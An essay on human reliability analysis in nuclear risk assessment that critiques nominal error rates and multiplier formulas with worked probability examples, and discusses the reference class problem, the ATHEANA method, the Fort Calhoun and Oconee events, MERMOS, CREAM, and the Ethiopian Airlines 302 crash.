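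Hollnagel's argument is effective against the idea that people have an intrinsic tendency to fail. People always perform tasks in some circumstances, so no observation could measure how often they fail independent of circumstances. Defining the tendency as whatever remains after correcting for every condition doesn't avoid the problem, because the correction has to start from some condition, and the result depends on which one. Hollnagel has also come to regard talk of the reliability of cognitive processes as a product of how risk analysts think.

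This objection does not apply to a conditional rate. Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level and at a lower temperature on a mountain, where air pressure is lower. Its boiling point is meaningful even though no single pressure gives the true one, and a cook in the mountains can correct the sea-level figure for altitude. A nominal rate can work in the same way if the analyst states the reference conditions and knows how to correct for others. However, the corrections in HRA have much less evidence to support them than the well-tested formula physicists use for boiling points.

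### One crew with two failure rates

An average rate follows from the conditional rates and from how often each context occurs. Write F for failure and c for a context, and let the list of contexts cover every case without overlapping. Then

P(F) = Σ P(F|c) × P(c)

where the sum runs over all the contexts. P(F|c) is the conditional rate, P(c) is the share of occasions on which the context occurs, and P(F) is the average rate.

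In an invented example, a crew fails at a task with probability 0.001 in ordinary conditions and 0.3 when the instruments are misleading. At one plant the instruments mislead the crew on 1 percent of occasions:

P(F) = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3 ≈ 0.004

At another plant they do so on 10 percent of occasions:

P(F) = 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.3 ≈ 0.031

The average is nearly eight times as high at the second plant, although the crew is the same and would behave the same way at either. Anyone who treated the first plant's 0.004 as a fact about operators would greatly underestimate the average at the second.

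The example also supports Hollnagel's advice on where to look. In 10,000 tasks at the second plant, about 309 fail, and 300 of those involve misleading instruments. Training that halved the failures in ordinary conditions would prevent 4 or 5 of the 309. Repairing the instruments so that they misled the crew as rarely as at the first plant would prevent about 270.

If failures are a function of the context, each context still has its own failure probability, P(F|c), because a function gives a value for every input. The analyst needs probabilities even if the context completely determines the outcome. Suppose that in 3 out of every 10 cases with misleading instruments, a backup alarm is also dead and every crew fails, while in the other 7 the alarm sounds and every crew succeeds. The conditional failure rates for these finer contexts are 1 and 0, but the analyst still has to know how often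 the alarm is dead. Until someone finds out whether the alarm is working, 0.3 remains the right figure for misleading instruments.

Accident studies, which Hollnagel offers as evidence, can show which contexts recur before failures, but estimating the failure rate in a context also requires counting the successes. At the first plant, about 40 tasks in 10,000 fail, and 30 of the 40 involve misleading instruments. An investigator who reads only the accident files will find misleading instruments in three quarters of them and may conclude that such instruments make crews fail. But crews succeed in 70 of the 100 tasks that involve misleading instruments, and investigators seldom open a file on a success.

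Averages cause a further problem once they enter an event tree. Suppose that the crew at the first plant has two such tasks to do, one after the other, and that the same instruments serve both. Suppose also that within either context, failing at one task does not affect the other. The chance of failing at both is then

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.3² ≈ 0.0009

An analyst who multiplies the two averages gets 0.004 × 0.004, or 0.000016, which is less than a fiftieth of the correct figure. Both averages are right, but averaging before multiplying hides that bad instruments make errors more likely on both tasks at once. This is a serious objection to putting average rates into a risk model, because many of the accidents covered by a reactor study require several things to go wrong together. The analyst can fix the problem with ordinary PRA methods by adding a branch for whether the instruments are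 misleading, placing it before the crew's actions, and using the conditional rates after it.

### What the multipliers assume

The usual formula multiplies a nominal rate by one or more factors, and critics sometimes object to this form itself. The form alone is harmless. For any baseline b greater than zero, an analyst can write

P(F|c) = b × m(c), where m(c) = P(F|c) ÷ b

The same two conditional rates therefore fit many baselines:

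| Baseline | Multiplier in ordinary conditions | Multiplier with misleading instruments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 300 |
| 0.004 | 0.25 | 75 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 30 |

Every row gives the same failure rates, 0.001 and 0.3, so no experiment could show which baseline is the real one. To that extent the baseline is a convention, like measuring mountains from sea level. Defenders of HRA therefore cannot claim to have discovered it, although showing that context matters does not refute it.

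Mixing the conventions can still cause errors. The first plant's average of 0.004 already includes the occasions with misleading instruments. An analyst who takes it from a database as the nominal rate, and then applies the multiplier of 300 meant for the rate under ordinary conditions, gets an impossible failure probability of 1.2. With less extreme numbers, the same mistake would go unnoticed.

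When analysts use multipliers to predict rates that nobody has measured, they make two assumptions that can be false. They assume that the effect of two conditions together is the product of their separate effects, and that a multiplier found for one task holds for another.

In an invented example, an operator selecting a switch has a failure rate of 0.001 in ordinary conditions, 0.002 when hurried, and 0.003 when the labels are unclear. The multipliers are therefore 2 for hurry and 3 for unclear labels, so the formula predicts a rate of 0.006 when both apply. But suppose operators normally cope with unclear labels by reading them twice, hurried operators don't have time to do this, and the true rate is 0.05. The prediction is then about eight times too low, even though each multiplier is correct on its own.

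The product can also be much too high. Suppose noise raises the chance of missing a spoken instruction from 0.001 to 0.02, and a faulty intercom does the same. The formula gives 0.4 for both together. But if the crew uses hand signals whenever speech is unreliable, a faulty intercom makes no further difference in a noisy room, and the rate stays at 0.02.

Applying one task's multiplier to another task can go wrong in the same way. Hurry doubled the failure rate for selecting a switch. If hurry raises the failure rate for diagnosing a fault from 0.01 to 0.2, the multiplier for diagnosis is 20. An analyst who uses the switch task's multiplier of 2 will then estimate a failure rate of 0.02, a tenth of the actual rate.

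The formula is attractive because it needs so few numbers. Fifteen conditions that are each either present or absent make 32,768 possible contexts, too many for anyone to measure the failure rate in each, and the formula covers them all with one baseline and fifteen multipliers. However, Dougherty noticed that even methods built entirely on such conditions use only a few of them, presumably because the rest have little effect. If only three conditions matter, there are eight contexts, and researchers could test them all in a simulator without assuming anything about how the conditions combine.

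### Which group a case belongs to

There is no natural level of detail for describing a context. "Misleading instruments" covers both a gauge that sticks and a gauge that reads slightly high, and crews may fail at different rates with each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One event belongs to many groups with different rates, and it is not obvious which rate to use.

The Davis-Besse operator who pressed the wrong buttons belonged to several groups: trained operators selecting a control, who are rarely wrong; people using a control for the first time; and operators who have just lost the main water supply. The estimated probability that he would press the wrong pair could differ greatly depending on which group it is based on. He may have been the only person who ever belonged to all three groups at once at that panel.

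Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, define the problem as arising when an individual belongs to two groups with different rates and neither group contains the other. An old recommendation, which they trace to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the most specific group with reliable data. This works when one group contains the other, but it doesn't determine which group to use when they merely overlap.

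They illustrate this with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended, of whom only 10 paid. The crowd included 10 boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Only Alfred was both a scout and a Canadian. The probability that he got in without paying is 99 percent based on the whole crowd, 10 percent based on the scouts and 33 percent based on the Canadians.

We can tell from the counts that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one person must be in both groups, and that person can only be Alfred. Someone who had only the three percentages could not have worked this out. This is also a reason for a database of human failures to keep the circumstances with each record instead of publishing only the rates.

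The same problems apply to equipment. A pump's failure rate depends on whether the analyst groups it with pumps of the same make, pumps at the same plant, or pumps that have stood idle for a month. Both backup pumps at Davis-Besse tripped in the same way within minutes of each other. If such pumps failed independently an average of once in 100 starts, the two would fail together once in 10,000 starts, but these two had started under the same conditions. Hollnagel's contrast between human and technical parts is therefore a matter of degree. Manufacturers can test pumps in large numbers and specify their operating conditions, which keeps the conditional rates closer together and the mix of contexts steadier. Where they can't, a pump's nominal failure rate has the same defects as an operator's nominal error rate.

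The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argued that the problem affects the other main interpretations of probability as well as the one that defines probabilities as frequencies. A frequency needs a group to count in. Some philosophers instead treat a probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, but they still have to say which features belong to the set-up.

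Reading probabilities as degrees of belief does not help much either, which matters for HRA because so many of its numbers come from expert judgement. The philosopher of medicine Jonathan Fuller recommended this reading for doctors who apply probabilities to individual patients. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that the hard part is deciding which objective considerations should constrain the belief, and that this raises the choice of group again. An expert who puts a crew's chance of failure at 0.05 has some set of comparable crews in mind, even if nobody writes it down.

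Hájek's own solution is to treat conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and use them to define the probability of A given B, as P(A and B) ÷ P(B). If conditional probability comes first, the question of which group gives an event's true probability has no answer because it is incomplete, like asking how far away Toledo is without giving a starting point. Without a stated context, a human error probability is incomplete in the same way, and so is a pump's failure rate or a patient's risk of dying within a year. Hollnagel's complaint about nominal rates is therefore correct, and it applies to every probability in the risk model.

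Hájek concedes that this does not settle which condition to use when making a decision. Adding detail makes the group more relevant but leaves fewer cases in it. If 1 percent of 1,000 recorded jobs involve misleading instruments, the record contains 10 such jobs, with perhaps 3 failures. The 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate would then run from about 7 to 65 percent. Dividing the 10 jobs by shift and experience would leave one or two in each group.

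Roth and Tolbert show that the difficulty shrinks when someone makes many predictions and can check them. They consider two statistical models that both match the recorded rates in every group anyone has tested, but often differ in their predictions for individual cases. The cases where the predictions differ form a new group that can be tested. Suppose this group contains 500 maintenance jobs, and one model predicts a failure rate of 2 percent, or 10 failures, while the other predicts 8 percent, or 40 failures. The plant's records can't match both predictions, so the modeler can correct whichever model is wrong and repeat the comparison until little difference remains.

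This is encouraging for frequent failures such as maintenance errors and wrong doses. It is less helpful for an emergency that no plant has yet had, where two HRA teams' estimates may differ tenfold and there are no records to test them against. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for single predictions, and the most important numbers in a reactor study are close to being single predictions.

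### Different people in the same context

After describing Davis-Besse, Dougherty wrote that "context is everything", though near the start of the same paper he had written that the reliability of an action may depend only partly on its context. The earlier statement makes the weak claim that failure rates change with the context, often by a large factor, so a rate is incomplete unless its context is given. Taken literally, "context is everything" makes the strong claim that context alone produces behavior and that anyone in the same context has the same chance of failing. Hollnagel's statement that failures are a function of the context could mean either.

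Testing the weak claim requires keeping the people the same and changing the context. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe how pilots performed differently after designers changed the controls, so the pilots' supposed carelessness had depended on the cockpit. This is better evidence than a collection of accident reports because it includes what happened after the context changed.

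Testing the strong claim means keeping the context the same and changing the people. Another of Woods and Cook's cases does this, although they use it for a different purpose. In 1796 the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed his assistant, David Kinnebrook, because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. The astronomer Friedrich Bessel later studied the episode and found systematic factors behind such discrepancies, so the dismissal was a poor response to them. But one of those factors was the observer. Bessel compared experienced astronomers who timed the same stars with the same kind of equipment and found fairly steady differences between them, and astronomers learned to correct for each observer's "personal equation".

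Hollnagel's own work with Amalberti supports the same conclusion, since the controller and the psychologist disagreed while watching the same air traffic control sessions. At Davis-Besse, a colleague in the control room raised the option of feed and bleed, but the supervisor chose to wait. Crews that face the same scripted emergency in a simulator also differ in how well they cope.

A defender of the strong claim can answer that these people were not in the same context. The psychologist had different training from the controller, and the supervisor at Davis-Besse had a different responsibility from his colleague. This reply has some merit, since most definitions of context include a person's goals and information. Simon similarly proposed treating the contents of a person's memory as part of the environment. But the reply makes the claim impossible to refute, because any two people who act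 differently have different pasts, and a defender can always count the relevant difference as context. The claim is testable only if the analyst describes the context without knowing who will be on shift, and in that form it is false.

The assumption that people are interchangeable may be closer to the truth in a control room than elsewhere. Dougherty thought human performance was so interesting to model because people's beliefs, attitudes and goals vary, and he wanted to keep the setting narrow for that reason. Reactor operators share much of their training, work in crews and follow written procedures, which should reduce the differences between them. An analyst would have less reason to make this assumption in medicine or on the roads.

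Differences between people do not bring back the intrinsic tendency, however. Suppose that the rates in the earlier example, 0.001 and 0.3, were themselves averages over two crews that do equal shares of the work:

| | Ordinary conditions | Misleading instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 0.0004 | 0.5 |
| Crew B | 0.0016 | 0.1 |

Crew A might be quick and trust its gauges, while Crew B stops to compare them and is sometimes late as a result. Overall, Crew A fails about half as often as Crew B if the readings are misleading on 1 occasion in 1,000, but about twice as often if they are misleading on 1 in 100. The order changes at roughly 3 in 1,000. If one crew had the lower failure rate in every context, it could reasonably be called more reliable, though its average would still vary from plant to plant. These crews differ, but neither has a failure rate, or even a rank, that holds from plant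 to plant. A manager who judged them by their records in ordinary conditions would pick Crew A, and would get about twice as many failures as with Crew B at a plant where the readings are misleading 1 percent of the time.

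## Methods that put context before error

If a failure probability is meaningful only in a stated context, analysts need to find the contexts that matter and estimate how often each occurs and how often crews fail in it. ATHEANA's developers tried to create a method that did all three and still produced a number for the risk model. The method is much better at finding dangerous contexts than at measuring how often crews fail in them, and in places it relies on the nominal rates that its developers had criticised.

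### How ATHEANA finds contexts

Older methods estimate the chance of a random error under the conditions that a risk model assumes. Analysts who follow the NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000) instead estimate the chance that conditions will arise in which an error is very likely. The developers had in mind events at American plants. An NRC office had found 14 in 41 months in which people wrongly bypassed or disabled a safety system, much as the crew at Three Mile Island had done. Risk models seldom included such errors of commission.

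The analysts begin with a base-case scenario, which describes how the plant and crew should behave after a particular initiating event. After a small leak of reactor coolant, for example, the pressure falls, pumps automatically inject water into the cooling system, and the crew works through the emergency procedure. The analysts then choose a human failure event, such as the loss of this injection, and list the unsafe actions that could cause it, such as stopping two of the pumps too early. An action is unsafe if it leaves the plant less safe, whatever the operators' reasons. The developers mostly avoid the word "error" because it suggests blame, and they thought circumstances had almost always "set up" the operators who took such actions.

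The analysts next search for deviations from the base case. They apply guide words such as "larger", "smaller", "faster" and "slower" to the event. They check the decision points in the procedures for conditions that would send the crew down the wrong branch. They also look for shared equipment, such as a power supply, whose failure would produce several puzzling symptoms at once. Finally, they look for anything they missed in the earlier searches.

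Three Mile Island shows why deviations matter. A risk model would have classed the accident as a small leak, and in the base case for a small leak the water level falls in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure. But this leak was through a relief valve on the pressurizer itself. The level read high and the control room indicator wrongly showed the valve as closed, so the accident did not look like a small leak to the crew.

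In a 2004 paper, Forester and colleagues responded to the concern that such a search only collects freak cases. Jain (2004) circulated the paper to the NRC's safety advisers in *Status Report for the ACRS Joint Subcommittees*. Forester and colleagues argue that a plant has thousands of components, so several are probably out of order at any moment. If a plant had 5,000 independent components, each unavailable 0.1 percent of the time, an average of five would be unavailable at once, and everything would be working less than 1 percent of the time. Most of these faults would not affect the crew, but some might, and the base case leaves them all out.

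A deviation can combine with performance-shaping factors, such as poor training or an unclear display, to produce an error-forcing context. The NRC defines this as their combined effect when they "create a situation in which human error is likely". The factors often work through habits that normally help. For example, operators diagnose many events by matching them to a familiar pattern, which is fast and usually right but can lead them to the wrong response when an event differs slightly from the familiar one.

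The search can be useful without any numbers. In an early trial of ATHEANA, analysts found a scenario that could give operators trouble, and the plant added it to its operator training without calculating how much it contributed to the risk of core damage.

### From contexts to a probability

For one unsafe action in one accident scenario, Forester and colleagues give the formula

P(HFE|S) = Σ P(EFCᵢ|S) × P(UA|EFCᵢ, S)

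S is the accident scenario, HFE the human failure event, UA the unsafe action, and EFCᵢ one of the contexts that could arise within the scenario. This applies the averaging formula from the previous section within a single scenario.

Suppose that the scenario is a small leak and the unsafe action is stopping the injection pumps too early. In 1 percent of leaks the main pressure gauge reads too high, and half of all crews then stop the pumps. In another 5 percent the leak is in a place that makes the water level misleading, and one crew in ten stops them. In the remaining 94 percent, one crew in 1,000 does so. The total is

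0.01 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.94 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

If the analysts had not thought of the faulty gauge and had counted those leaks as ordinary, their estimate would have been about 0.006. The formula is correct either way, but it only accounts for contexts that the analysts have already identified.

Analysts can often use equipment records or engineering calculations to estimate how likely a context is. Some performance-shaping factors don't need a separate estimate because plant conditions cause them. For example, if the procedure does not cover a certain kind of leak, the lack of guidance has a probability of 1 whenever that leak occurs.

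The probability of the unsafe action in that context is much harder to estimate. For a context so compelling that the action is "virtually certain", the NRC recommended a probability of 0.5, with an uncertainty range from 0.5 to 1. This is a strange value for something virtually certain, though the developers said they were not demanding much precision at this stage. For a context that is not compelling at all, the NRC recommended whichever older method the plant's risk assessment already used, so ordinary conditions keep their nominal rate. That is defensible if someone has stated those conditions, but it means ATHEANA supplements the older methods rather than replacing them.

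Most contexts fall between these extremes. For these, the NRC prefers to rely on the people who train the operators, since they may have watched many crews face similar conditions in a simulator. Their observations would then come close to a real conditional rate. If the trainers have no such experience, the analysts have to use a model or their own judgement.

The analysts also need the probability that nobody corrects the unsafe action in time. That probability depends on the same context, because a crew that has misunderstood the plant will tend to interpret later signs to fit its mistake.

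### Fort Calhoun, July 1992

In *Human errors of commission revisited* (1997), Dougherty tested an early version of ATHEANA on an event at the Fort Calhoun nuclear plant in Nebraska. The event included a misleading context, an unsafe action and a chance to correct the action.

At 11:36 p.m. on 3 July 1992, an electrical fault during maintenance closed the valves that feed steam to the turbine. The reactor could no longer release its heat normally, so the pressure in its cooling system rose and the reactor shut down automatically. Relief valves opened to lower the pressure and then closed again, but a separate safety valve stayed partly open. According to the NRC (1992), the crew could not isolate the resulting leak. About 21,500 gallons of contaminated water ended up in the containment building.

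The pumps for safety injection started automatically. The procedure allowed the crew to stop them only if four conditions held:

- The water in the reactor cooling system was at least 20°F below its boiling point.
- The pressurizer was at least 45 percent full, and its level was not falling.
- At least one steam generator was available to remove heat.
- The water in the reactor vessel reached at least the top of the outlet pipe.

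Because the boiling point rises with pressure, operators need a pressure reading to work out the 20-degree margin. The only pressure gauge on the front panel was reading too high, which made the water seem further from boiling than it was. Two other gauges were on a back panel, out of the crew's sight. About ten minutes after the reactor shut down, the operators stopped two of the three injection pumps. The procedure would have allowed this if the front gauge had been right.

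The crew had information that could have exposed the fault. A computer display compared the three pressure readings and indicated a mismatch, but so cryptically that the senior operator assumed the display was broken. The shift technical advisor, an engineer whose job is to give the crew an independent view, looked through the display's other screens, found the conflicting readings and told the senior operator. The operator at the panel insisted that his gauge was right. The advisor was from a different team because of the holiday weekend, and the senior operator believed the panel operator, whom he usually worked with.

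About 19 minutes after the shutdown, a disk on the tank collecting the leak burst, as designed, and water started to reach the containment building. This raises the building's pressure, radiation level and water level, all of which operators can see. The crew had already declared an alert. Over the next hour they started and stopped pumps to adjust the injection. At 2:18 a.m. a display indicated a possible pocket of steam at the top of the reactor vessel, which Dougherty thought the earlier reduction in injection might have caused. The mistake had a negligible effect on the outcome, and one official review praised the crew's teamwork.

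An ATHEANA analyst could have found much of this in advance. The base case would be a small leak with working gauges, and the deviation would be a pressure gauge that reads high. The position of the other gauges, the cryptic display and the unfamiliar advisor would complete the error-forcing context, and stopping the pumps would be the unsafe action. The analyst probably would not have predicted this exact combination, but by asking what happens if the front gauge is wrong, they would have found that the crew had no easy way to check it. The plant could have fixed that without knowing how likely any of these events were.

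### Whether a forced action can be an error

Dougherty objected to the term "error-forcing" with an argument he credited to another risk analyst, Martin Stutzke. The argument is that an action is an error only if the operator could have succeeded, and a context that really forces the action leaves no chance of success, so an action cannot be both forced and an error.

The argument succeeds against the literal meaning of the term but is much weaker against the calculation, because a conditional failure rate can equal 1, as it did for the crews with a dead backup alarm in the previous section. The NRC also stated in 2000 that the term means the unsafe action becomes more likely, not that it is guaranteed.

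The dilemma is more useful when applied to individual people. Dougherty judged that the operator at the front panel had been forced and had made no error, since his gauge showed enough margin and nothing else on his panel contradicted it. Dougherty called the senior operator's decision a mistake because the senior operator had received a correct report and rejected it. Both men were in the same control room during the same event, but only the senior operator had the information needed to succeed. An analyst who treats the crew as a single operator in a single context would miss this difference.

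It also affects where a plant should look for improvements. If the gauge alone determines what the panel operator does, the remaining uncertainty is how often the gauge fails, which an instrument technician can estimate better than a psychologist. But other senior operators might have believed the advisor, so the analyst still needs a probability for the senior operator's decision.

### One accident, two estimates

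Dougherty had a more serious objection to the numbers. ATHEANA's developers had published an example in 1996 in which operators wrongly end safety injection during a small leak and do not restore it before the core is damaged. Dougherty recalculated the risk using Fort Calhoun's procedures:

| | 1996 ATHEANA example | Dougherty's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Small leaks per year | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Probability that the pressurizer level reading fails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
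| Probability that pressure gauges stick high | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability that operators stop injection and do not restore it | 0.15 | 0.00025 |
| Core damage events per year | 0.000015 | 0.000000025 |

The ATHEANA example implies one such accident in about 67,000 years of operation, and Dougherty's estimate implies one in 40 million. Dougherty also disputed two of the equipment figures but left them unchanged, so the whole difference, a factor of 600, comes from the human part of the estimate.

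To get his human figure, he started with 0.032 for misinterpreting the symptoms, a value from an older method called INTENT, and multiplied it by 6 because people perform worse in the early morning. The result, 0.19, is close to the 0.15 in the ATHEANA example, so the two sides nearly agreed on how likely the initial mistake was. He then multiplied by 0.5 for the chance that the technical advisor would fail to correct it, and by 0.14 for the chance of the same failure by the plant's technical support centre, a team of operators and managers called in from home during an emergency. Finally, he multiplied by 0.14 twice more for the strong new signs that would appear over the following hours.

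The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about whether anyone corrects the mistake. Dougherty considered it "not credible" that a crew would leave injection off for hours despite contrary evidence. After Three Mile Island, plants had rewritten their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms without first diagnosing the accident. Several of these procedures would have required the crew to turn the pumps back on. Dougherty complained that ATHEANA's developers, while looking for everything that could make the crew fail, had left out most of what would help it succeed.

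This criticism is fair, since a context includes helpful conditions as well as harmful ones. But Dougherty's result depends heavily on the three factors of 0.14, which express only a moderate link between one failure to notice and the next. If the link were as strong as he assumed for the technical advisor, each factor would be 0.5, and core damage would be nearly 50 times as likely as he estimated.

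An event at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina in March 1991 suggests that the link can be very strong. The NRC used it to show how a crew can explain away a long series of signs. The reactor was shut down for maintenance, and somebody had fitted a temporary cover to the wrong pipe. When workers opened a valve to test it, cooling water began draining out of the system. The operators ignored the first sign, an alarm for a high water level in a sump, because minor leakage often filled that sump. When the water level in the reactor vessel fell, they suspected the gauge. They attributed a second sump alarm to cleaning work. They checked the line the workers had opened only after seven signs over about 23 minutes.

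A conventional analyst might have put the crew's chance of missing a sign at 0.1 for most of these signs and 0.003 for the falling level in the vessel. If the chances are independent, the probability of missing the first five is 0.1 × 0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 3 in 10 million. The crew took some action before the end, but not the action that would have stopped the leak. Oconee shows that new signs may add little protection if the crew already has an innocent explanation for each. It does not refute Dougherty, because the plant was shut down and the crew still prevented damage in time.

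Dougherty's alternative also has the same form as the methods he wanted to replace. He took a probability from a table and multiplied it by several factors, although he chose the factors with much more attention to one plant. Neither he nor ATHEANA's developers had a count of how often crews recover from such a mistake.

### The advisory committee and the borrowed numbers

By late 1999 ATHEANA's developers had revised their report, and the NRC asked its panel of independent experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to review it. The committee responded in a letter dated 15 December, *NUREG-1624, Revision 1, "Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines"* (1999). It called the method's central idea, the move from "human error" to context and its effects, an "appropriate paradigm shift", and judged the qualitative part of the method to be at an advanced stage.

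The committee was much less satisfied with the rest. It found the report's use of "error-forcing context" inconsistent, because the report defined the term as a situation in which error is likely but also described some such contexts as too weak to make error any more likely. The committee asked for a different term, but the final report of May 2000 kept both the term and the inconsistency. The NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* (2007) also kept the term but defined it more loosely, as a situation in which unsafe actions are "more likely to occur".

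The committee also doubted that ATHEANA was worth the effort. A full search requires a team of human reliability experts, operators and risk analysts, and the committee feared that this much work would stop people from trying the method. It wanted a screening process to decide which actions deserved a full search. The developers had applied ATHEANA to a fire, but the committee was not convinced that the results were sufficiently better than those of simpler methods. The fire study was a weak test of what ATHEANA could do because it did not explicitly identify the error-forcing contexts, but the developers were responsible for providing a stronger test.

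The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards concluded that the quantitative part "still needs significant development". One reason was that the report proposed to borrow numbers from the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the engineer Jeremy Williams had published in 1988. The committee found no effort to adapt HEART to its new purpose. The committee thought the numbers would be used to estimate the probability of a context, but the version published five months later uses them to estimate the probability of an unsafe action in a given context.

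HEART is itself a method of nominal rates and multipliers. It assigns an error probability of 0.003 to restoring a system to its original state by following a procedure, with some checking. An unfamiliar situation can multiply this by up to 17, and a shortage of time by up to 11. If both apply fully, the probability is 0.003 × 17 × 11, or about 0.56. An ATHEANA team could spend weeks working out how a faulty gauge, a cryptic display and an unfamiliar colleague would act together, and then get its probability from a nominal rate and two separately chosen multipliers.

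### Asking experts instead

ATHEANA's developers came to agree that borrowing numbers from older methods did not work. Forester and colleagues explain that those methods had no proper place for the contexts that ATHEANA's search uncovers, so analysts needed a good deal of creativity and judgement to use them. The developers decided to make that judgement explicit and control it with a formal procedure. They took much of the structure from earlier guidance on estimating earthquake risks, which the advisory committee had criticised them for neglecting.

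A facilitator brings together trainers, operators and risk analysts, and describes the scenario and its context. The group discusses how clearly the instruments would show what is happening, whether the procedures would lead the crew to the right action anyway, and how much time and how many people the crew would have. It then checks a list of about 50 further factors. The group considers these factors together because one can cancel or strengthen another. For instance, a heavy workload may not matter if the crew insists on following its procedures at a steady pace.

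Each expert then works alone to estimate the probability of the unsafe action. To express uncertainty, the expert gives seven values. The first is a worst case, which the true probability has only a 1 percent chance of exceeding, and the second is a best case, which it has only a 1 percent chance of falling below. Starting with the extremes is meant to stop people from fixing on one number and adjusting it too little. Experts who are not used to probabilities get a simple scale, on which crews that are "likely" to fail do so about 5 times in 10, those that fail "infrequently" about 1 time in 10, and those that are "unlikely" to fail about 1 time in 100. Afterwards everyone explains their evidence, the facilitator challenges it, and the group agrees on a final set of values.

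This procedure deals with interactions between conditions far better than multiplication does. It also makes the experts state their reasons, so that others can dispute them. Forester and colleagues tried it in three risk assessments of individual plants and considered the results reasonable, because the experts' estimates were fairly similar and the experts accepted what their estimates implied. Neither reason is evidence that the estimates were accurate, since experts who have trained at the same plant and just heard the same briefing may agree on a figure that is ten times too low.

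Forester and colleagues acknowledge the risks of relying on expert judgement. In studies of people's judgement, ranges that should have contained the true value 98 percent of the time missed it in about half of the cases. The best and worst cases in the ATHEANA procedure are the ends of such a range. Most of the people in those studies knew little about either the subject or probability, and experienced weather forecasters do much better. However, forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, whereas experts on reactor emergencies hardly ever learn whether their estimates were right. The simple scale these experts receive at the start may also pull their answers towards 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01.

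The paper also proposes a library of past estimates, each stored with a description of its context, so that analysts could compare a new case with similar ones. This would make estimates more consistent, but it would make them more accurate only if the library also contained observed failure rates, for example from simulators, which the authors hoped to add.

Forester and colleagues accept that a nominal rate with multipliers may work for a well-defined task in mild conditions. They think it fails when the crew is losing control of the situation, because then even deciding which task to carry out is difficult. Their position is more moderate than Hollnagel's because it keeps a limited role for the older methods.

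### Crews in MERMOS and ratings in CREAM

*TEAM-SimHRA* (2026), which proposes simulating control room teams with language models, argues that no generation of HRA has moved beyond "a single operator, a single error probability". This is partly right about ATHEANA. Its experts discuss how crew members communicate, but then assign one probability to the crew's action. They don't model who tells what to whom, although that communication decided the outcome at Fort Calhoun.

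The complaint does not apply to MERMOS, a method that the French electricity company EDF developed in the 1990s. Its analysts treat the crew, the procedures and the control room as one system with a mission, such as restoring cooling within a certain time. They write scenarios in which a way of working that usually makes sense, such as keeping to the current plan, would cause the mission to fail. For each scenario, they estimate how likely the situation is, how likely the system is to work in that way, and how likely it is to continue for too long. They then add up the probabilities of the scenarios. The analysts do not have to assume that anyone made an error, but they still depend on experts for many of their probabilities.

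The extended version of Hollnagel's CREAM has a similar problem. An analyst decides which cognitive function a step requires, such as observation or planning, looks up a nominal failure probability for it, and adjusts that probability for the working conditions. Hollnagel criticised other methods for the same structure, though they used tasks instead of cognitive functions. In *Failures without errors* (2004), Yushi Fujita and Hollnagel tried to remove this structure by calculating a mean failure rate from ratings of the working conditions, without nominal probabilities for cognitive functions.

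However, ratings alone cannot produce a failure rate. Suppose an analyst rates three conditions as harmful, one as helpful and the rest as neutral. These ratings don't show whether crews fail once in 10 attempts or once in 10,000. A formula might double the failure rate for each harmful condition and halve it for each helpful one. The failure rate would then be four times the rate in neutral conditions, which is 0.004 if the neutral rate is 1 in 1,000 and 0.04 if it is 1 in 100. The formula needs a known failure rate for at least one set of conditions and evidence for how much each rating changes that rate.

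CREAM's simpler version gives a range of failure probabilities for each of four degrees of control a crew may have over a situation, from careful planning to near panic. A formula scaled to these ranges would be only as reliable as they are. A better starting point would be to rate the conditions in a simulator, run many crews through the same task, and count how many fail. This would give a failure rate conditional on observed conditions.

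## What lists of performance factors leave out

Like a failure rate for observed conditions, a list of performance-shaping factors does not explain how those conditions led to failures. An analyst may rate the workload as high, the training as poor and the display as unclear, but these ratings don't show which conditions caused the others, what they led people to do, or whether removing one of them would have changed the outcome. This information matters a great deal for preventing failures, though it may matter little for predicting them.

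### One crash as a list and as a sequence

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019. In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri name poor training, poor communication, noise and stress among the factors that affected the pilots, but the same four factors could describe many flights that landed safely.

The sequence of events is more informative. Soon after take-off, the left sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air failed. It read 74.5 degrees, while the right one never went above 15.3. The false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The procedure then required the crew to switch off the autothrottle, which controls engine power, but they left it on and the aircraft flew too fast. The false reading also activated MCAS, software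 that automatically pushes the nose down and that the pilots' training had not covered. After the second activation, the pilots followed their checklist and cut the electric power to the stabilizer on the tail, which stopped MCAS. They then had to move the stabilizer with a hand wheel, but at that speed the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They switched the power back on to use the electric control, and MCAS pushed the nose down a final time.

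One failed sensor caused the shaking column, the false instrument readings and the software's activation. An analyst who rated noise, displays and workload separately would make one fault look like three. The autothrottle affected the hand wheel through the plane's speed. The crew's own actions also changed their conditions during the flight, so no single rating of difficulty fits the whole event. *TEAM-SimHRA* similarly criticizes methods that treat stress and workload as fixed multipliers. A fixed multiplier would stay the same throughout the roughly 138 minutes that the crew at Three Mile Island held on to a wrong interpretation.

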